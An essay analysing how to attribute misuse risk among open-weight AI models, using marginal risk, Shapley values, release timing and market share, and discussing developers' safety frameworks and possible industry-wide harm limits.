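Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave an early statement of the marginal-risk approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted researchers to compare the risk from open models with the risk that would exist without them, for example from closed models and internet searches. Showing that an open model gives out dangerous information proves little if a search engine gives it out too.

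Reflection asks a narrower question than Kapoor and colleagues, because its baseline already includes a dozen open models while theirs includes none. Open models as a group could add a great deal of risk even if no single one adds any beyond the rest. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

### Why marginal risks need not add up

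Suppose expected harm is 100 a year with no AI model and 160 with model A, model B or both, because either one gives attackers all the help they can use. Each model adds 60 if it is the only one available and nothing if the other is already available. Adding up their separate effects therefore gives 120 or zero, depending on the comparison, but the models together add 60.

The Shapley value, which SaferAI used to divide uplift among factors, can also divide it among models, with the average taken over the orders in which they could arrive:

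share of model i = average over all orders of [H(earlier models and i) − H(earlier models)]

where H is expected harm. Model A arrives first in half of the orders and adds 60, and it arrives second in the other half and adds nothing. Its share is 30, and so is B's. With n interchangeable models, each has a share of 60/n, or about 4.6 for 13 models. The original 100 belongs to none of them.

A weaker model can have a positive share of the risk even if it adds none once a stronger model is available. Suppose B alone would raise harm from 100 to 130, while A alone or both together would raise it to 160. B then adds 30 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15 and A's is 45. Code World Model could be like B, adding no marginal risk at release but still having some share of the total.

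### Order of release

If A is already available as an open-weight model, B's developer cannot change that, so order of release is a better guide than the Shapley value to what B's developer can still prevent. Attributing harm by order of release gives A all 60 and B nothing. The Shapley value gives half the weight to the order in which B comes first, which did not happen.

But A's developer may not be responsible for an extra 60 every year. If B would have come out four months later anyway, A's release adds 60 × 4/12 = 20 in total. According to Zhang, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. A developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model might therefore bring the harm forward by about that long, if other developers would have released a similar open model on the usual schedule.

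This reasoning can also excuse two developers at once. If A and B are both ready for release, each company can say its own decision makes no difference because the other will go ahead. If both act on that belief, expected harm rises by 60, all of which they could have prevented by agreeing to wait.

### Market share and switching

Another method is to divide the harm by how much attackers use each model. If 90% of the added harm comes from attackers who use A and 10% from attackers who use B, A's share is 54 and B's is 6. But these shares equal the harm that withdrawing each model would prevent only if its users would not switch to the other one. The next table assumes that those who do switch get equally good help.

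| Users who would switch if their model were unavailable | Harm prevented by withdrawing only A | Harm prevented by withdrawing only B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 6 | 54 | 6 |
| Half | 27 | 3 | 42 | 18 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If no attacker would switch to another model, dividing the risk by use, by marginal risk or by the Shapley value gives the same result. The more readily attackers would switch, the less their current choice of model matters.

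Beam's general popularity is therefore a poor guide to its risk. FutureSearch ranks it tenth among open-weight models on a widely used index of overall ability, so most people who want a general-purpose model would probably choose another. An attacker might still choose Beam for a particular task, or turn to it if a better model became unavailable.

### Attackers who combine models

Attackers can also use several models together. One model might be better at planning and another at troubleshooting, or one might answer questions that the other refuses. The table compares three cases in which A and B are equally useful.

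| | Harm with one model | Harm with both | Added by a model when the other is available | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model is enough | 160 | 160 | 0 | 30 |
| Each adds something to the other | 160 | 190 | 30 | 45 |
| Attackers need both | 100 | 160 | 60 | 30 |

Each model has a Shapley value of 30 if either one is enough for attackers, and also if they need both. But withholding one model prevents nothing in the first case and all 60 in the second. A regulator who knew only the Shapley values could not tell whether blocking a release would help.

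Reflection's trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, but each participant used only one model. The trial therefore does not establish how much Beam adds for somebody who already has Kimi K3, which is what marginal risk depends on. A better design would give one group Kimi K3 and the other group both models. Benchmark averages also do not show how much a second model adds. If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, the share that at least one of them gets right could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The higher figure would help an attacker only if the attacker could tell which answer to trust.

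### Rules about competitors' models

Some developers' safety frameworks take other companies' models into account. Reflection gives its "Critical" cyber rating only to a model that contributes decisively to a severe attack or to a broader shift in favour of attackers, and only if that contribution would have been impossible with a released open model or a frontier model that lacks robust safeguards. Another company's weak safeguards can therefore make it easier for Reflection to release a model. For example, FAR.AI's finding that Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak could be a reason to include Grok's abilities in the baseline against which Reflection compares its own models.

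OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the example with interchangeable models, B would pass that check as soon as A was available. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, and this promise is therefore the stronger constraint. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments.

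Anthropic changed its own rule in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, since a pause by one company delays the harm only until a competitor catches up. But if several companies are level, none has a significant lead, and all could use the same reasoning to continue.

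### What to ask of a developer

A developer that accepts responsibility only for what its release adds would have to find the best models attackers could otherwise use and compare its own model with them in tests. For an open-weight model, it should run these tests after trying to remove the safeguards. It would hold the model back only if the model gave attackers more help than they already had. The main argument for this policy is that blocking a redundant model prevents no harm and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Reflection AI also argues that safety comes from research conducted in the open, not from "security through obscurity".

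Small increases can add up under this policy. If ten successive releases each raise expected harm by 5%, which each developer might call immaterial, expected harm rises by about 63% in total. One remedy would be to fix the baseline, for instance by comparing every release in a year with the models available on 1 January. This would show how much the risk had grown, but it could also block a model late in the year when attackers already had an equivalent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing decisions about open release on demonstrated safety and the risk in context instead of on precedent. A baseline that rises with every release comes close to relying on precedent, since each company's decision helps justify the next.

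Developers could address accumulation directly by estimating the total expected harm from all available models and stopping comparable releases before it passed an agreed limit. With a limit of 130, neither A nor B could come out. However, if A's developer ignored the limit, blocking B would leave expected harm at 160 and reward A's developer for breaking the rule. Supporters could reply that the limit has to bind everyone before the first release, which would require a government to impose it or developers to agree to it. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose them.

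Once a model's weights are public, an industry-wide limit can reduce existing harm only through measures outside the model, such as interdiction and better defences. Somebody has to pay for these, and shares of the total are more useful for dividing costs than for deciding which models to release. A regulator could charge each developer according to its Shapley value or how much attackers use its models. Dividing costs by market share has a legal precedent. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California allowed people harmed by the drug DES to claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to their sales, because victims often could not identify whose pills had caused the harm.

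Dividing the harm among AI models according to use would require records that nobody has for open-weight models, since developers can't monitor downloaded copies. The Shapley value instead requires a harm estimate for every possible combination of models, or 8,192 estimates for the 13 models in Reflection's comparison. Grouping similar models would make this manageable. With four groups, 16 estimates would be enough to divide the harm among the groups.

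Shapley charges would also affect companies' incentives. A third interchangeable model would reduce A's and B's charges from 30 to 20 each, so the first two developers would benefit from imitators. The third developer would pay 20 even though its release added no harm. It could reasonably object to the charge as a penalty for causing damage, but the charge is easier to defend as a contribution to protecting people from a risk that any one of the three models could have created alone.
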